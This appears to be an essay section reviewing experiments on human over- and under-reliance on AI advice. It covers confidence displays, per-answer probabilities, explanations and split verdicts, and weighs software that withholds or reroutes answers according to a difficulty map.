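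In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), participants answered 20 questions about meal planning with diabetes, and one group saw a chart comparing their own past performance with the AI's. The abstract lists this chart among the aids that significantly improved accuracy, but the results section gives a p-value of 0.092, which isn't significant by the usual standard. The group had 18 people, so the experiment was too small to settle whether the chart helped.

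### Following more often or choosing better

In the meal-planning study, people also took the AI's bad advice about as often as its good advice, which is a problem such displays have to fix. Across all 108 participants, when a person's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, the person switched to a right answer 42% of the time. When the person was right and the AI was wrong, the person gave up the right answer 46% of the time.

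A display can change how often people follow the model, or it can help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers call this ability discrimination, which is different from the discrimination of an IRT item. In an invented example, a model gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. A user who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one, because there are only two options.

| | User accepts | User refuses |
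|---|---|---|
| No display: model right | 56 | 24 |
| No display: model wrong | 14 | 6 |
| Reassuring display: model right | 72 | 8 |
| Reassuring display: model wrong | 18 | 2 |
| Informative display: model right | 62 | 18 |
| Informative display: model wrong | 8 | 12 |

With no display, the user accepts 70% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, and ends up with 56 + 6 = 62 correct. The reassuring display, such as a badge that reads "highly accurate", makes her accept 90% of both, and she gets 74 correct. With the informative display, she still accepts 70 answers, but a different set of 70, and she again gets 74 correct.

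Her accuracy is the same with both displays, but her reliance differs. The reassuring display raises her over-reliance from 70% to 90% and lowers her under-reliance to 10%. The informative display lowers both, over-reliance to 40% and under-reliance to 22.5%.

The reassuring display also helps only when the model is more accurate than the user. If the model got 40 of the 100 questions right, accepting 90% of its answers instead of 70% would lower her score from 46 to 42. A badge based on a model's strong subjects can therefore lower users' scores in subjects where they know more than the model.

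Schoeffer et al. make the same point more generally in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*. People who blindly follow an AI more often can become more accurate without getting any better at spotting its mistakes. The rate at which people follow an AI also doesn't determine their accuracy on its own. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow it two thirds of the time. They could be right on every question or on only a third of them.

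### Used cars and two assessments that agree

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested a display they expected to help people catch mistakes. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1. Some participants saw only the model's overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photos alone and the specifications alone. Half of each group got written explanations. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed.

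The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published results. Someone who couldn't tell good advice from bad at all would have a total of 100%.

| What participants saw | Right decisions | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice refused | Total of the two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 61.8% | 56.3% | 32.2% | 88.5% |
| With separate verdicts | 63.1% | 63.8% | 27.9% | 91.7% |
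| With an explanation | 63.9% | 60.0% | 28.2% | 88.2% |
| With both | 66.9% | 64.6% | 22.6% | 87.2% |

Participants who saw the most information were right about five percentage points more often than those who saw the least, but the total of the two errors hardly changed. These participants followed the AI's advice more often, which helped because the AI was usually right. They would have been right even more often, 75% of the time, if they had accepted every verdict without looking at the cars.

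Showing the separate verdicts had an effect only when the verdicts agreed. On those cars, it raised acceptance of right advice from 71% to 80%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that people overruled from 37.5% to 25%. Participants seem to have taken agreement as confirmation that the overall verdict was right, although it carried no information about that.

A chatbot that shows a map's success rate next to the model's own confidence could mislead people if the map relies on that same model to judge how hard the question is. The same mistake could affect both numbers, so each is only a weak check on the other.

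The experiment doesn't show that people would ignore a useful warning. The conflicts between verdicts didn't predict errors, and nobody told participants what a conflict meant or which decisions were right. A map's figures would at least estimate the chance of an error.

### Probabilities beside each answer

The display that works most like a map is a success probability beside each answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared such probabilities with written explanations on visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes from eight options, and on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Each group had 20 people, who each answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six.

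| Task and display | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions corrected | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

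In the third column, Cohen and colleagues counted a wrong prediction as corrected only if the person then found the right answer, which is hard with eight options. The column is therefore not simply the opposite of over-reliance.

On the puzzles, people corrected more than twice as many wrong predictions when shown probabilities as when shown explanations, but the differences between the four groups with AI help were not significant (p = 0.055). The comparison is also hard to interpret because the explanations came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's predictions, the probabilities came with those of a specialised puzzle-solving network, and the researchers selected puzzles separately for each group. People working alone had an accuracy of 24.6%. Every form of AI help more than doubled this, but no other form was significantly better than seeing the prediction by itself.

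On the LSAT questions, by contrast, people who read ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so they seem to have become better at telling the two apart. Their accuracy was 72.5%, well above the model's 60%. Showing people probabilities helped no more than showing them the prediction alone. The differences with explanations are large, but the paper prints the same test statistic for corrected errors and for accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake.

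An explanation of an LSAT answer may help because, unlike a probability, it gives readers reasoning they can check against the text. Cohen and colleagues had asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every option, so readers might also notice a better choice. In an earlier experiment with the puzzles, explanations made 27 people more confident but no more accurate, possibly because verbal descriptions of shapes are harder to check.

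These results are not a fair test of a well-calibrated map. The puzzle network's probabilities were raw outputs, not adjusted to match its real success rate. ChatGPT-5's were the numbers it gave when asked, and they were often very high for wrong answers, so a user who trusted them would have had good reason to accept many of the mistakes.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes earlier work in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's real accuracy but did not improve their decisions, because they couldn't tell right from wrong answers that had the same score. Even if a map accurately gives 80% for a hundred tax questions, a user who can't check the answers will treat them all alike. The probability should change what she does only if it is below her own chance of success, or low enough to make checking worthwhile.

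Some displays of uncertainty seem to make people check less. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more often, without making them better at finding errors. Marking it on the relations stated in an answer didn't change how often people agreed, but they clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, apparently treating the markings as a substitute for checking. A map could also make people check less, which would do much more harm on questions the model gets right 80% of the time than on questions it gets right 99% of the time.

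Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and counted seven in which an intervention improved people's reliance on AI, five in which it made reliance worse, and six with no clear effect.

### Letting software act on the map

If people use a map poorly, software could use it for them. A program would estimate the difficulty of each question, look up the model's success rate at that difficulty, and then show the answer, withhold it, or send the question to a stronger model or a person.

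Cohen and colleagues calculated how well a simple rule of this kind would have done on their puzzles. The rule used the AI's answer if the AI's top option was more than ten percentage points ahead of its second, and otherwise used the answer of the participant, who had seen the probabilities. It would have been right on 69.5% of the puzzles, compared with 60.5% for the participants and 60% for the AI.

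The gain came from reducing under-reliance, where people reject correct AI answers. For every 100 puzzles, the AI gets 60 right. Participants accepted about 45 of those 60 answers, and following the rule would have raised that to 57. Participants also corrected 15 of the 40 wrong answers, and following the rule would have kept 12 or 13 of those corrections. Overall, the rule would have added more than eleven right answers and lost two or three corrections.

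This result was calculated from existing answers, and no one worked under the rule. The calculation also treats each puzzle the same way for every participant, so the result depends on only ten puzzles. One more confident mistake by the AI would have removed much of the gain.

A program could use an IRT map to send only the hardest questions to a more expensive model, without the user having to know what the difficulty values mean. The first section's example model has an ability of 1. Given 100 questions at each of difficulties 0, 1 and 2, it gets 82, 50 and 18 right. A more expensive model with an ability of 2.5 would get 68 of the hardest hundred right, so sending it only those would raise the total from 150 to 200 out of 300. Sending it all 300 would raise the total to 256, so the hardest hundred account for nearly half of the possible improvement.

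If there is no better model, the program can withhold its answers to the hardest questions, which would block 82 wrong answers and 18 right ones. A user who accepts everything she sees would then have the same error rates as someone who followed the map perfectly with that cut-off. But she would lose the chance to do better than the map, for example by running the code or checking a reference and recognising ten of the 18 right answers. Withholding answers can also slow people down. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which removing direct answers often did this.

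If a company sets one cut-off for everybody, it will be too strict for some users and too lax for others. Filtering out the obvious failures also leaves a lawyer preparing a court filing with the mistakes that the map didn't predict, and she may check less carefully when most of what she sees is right.

Rerouting without telling users also undermines what they have learned about each model. A user who knows that one model is weak at geometry can't apply that knowledge if she doesn't know which model answered.

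When software uses the map to decide which answers to withhold, the loss that is hardest to notice comes from mistakes in the map. A user who is shown a success probability that is too low can still try the question, but if the software withholds the answer, nobody learns that it was right. This would happen often with an old map, because newer models are better. At the rate of progress METR measured on software tasks, a new model might succeed on 73% of the tasks where a six-month-old map gives 50%, and a program that withholds anything below 60% would block all of them.

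Software can leave part of the decision to the user. Srinivasan and Thomason had their simulated assistant offer decision aids when the user's trust was especially high or low, and found that this reduced inappropriate reliance. A program could likewise interrupt only when a user is about to accept an answer to a question outside the model's reliable range. It could also withhold the answer, notify the user, and let her request it. To check that the map is still accurate, the company could have the model answer one in every twenty withheld questions without showing users the answers, and have someone score the results.
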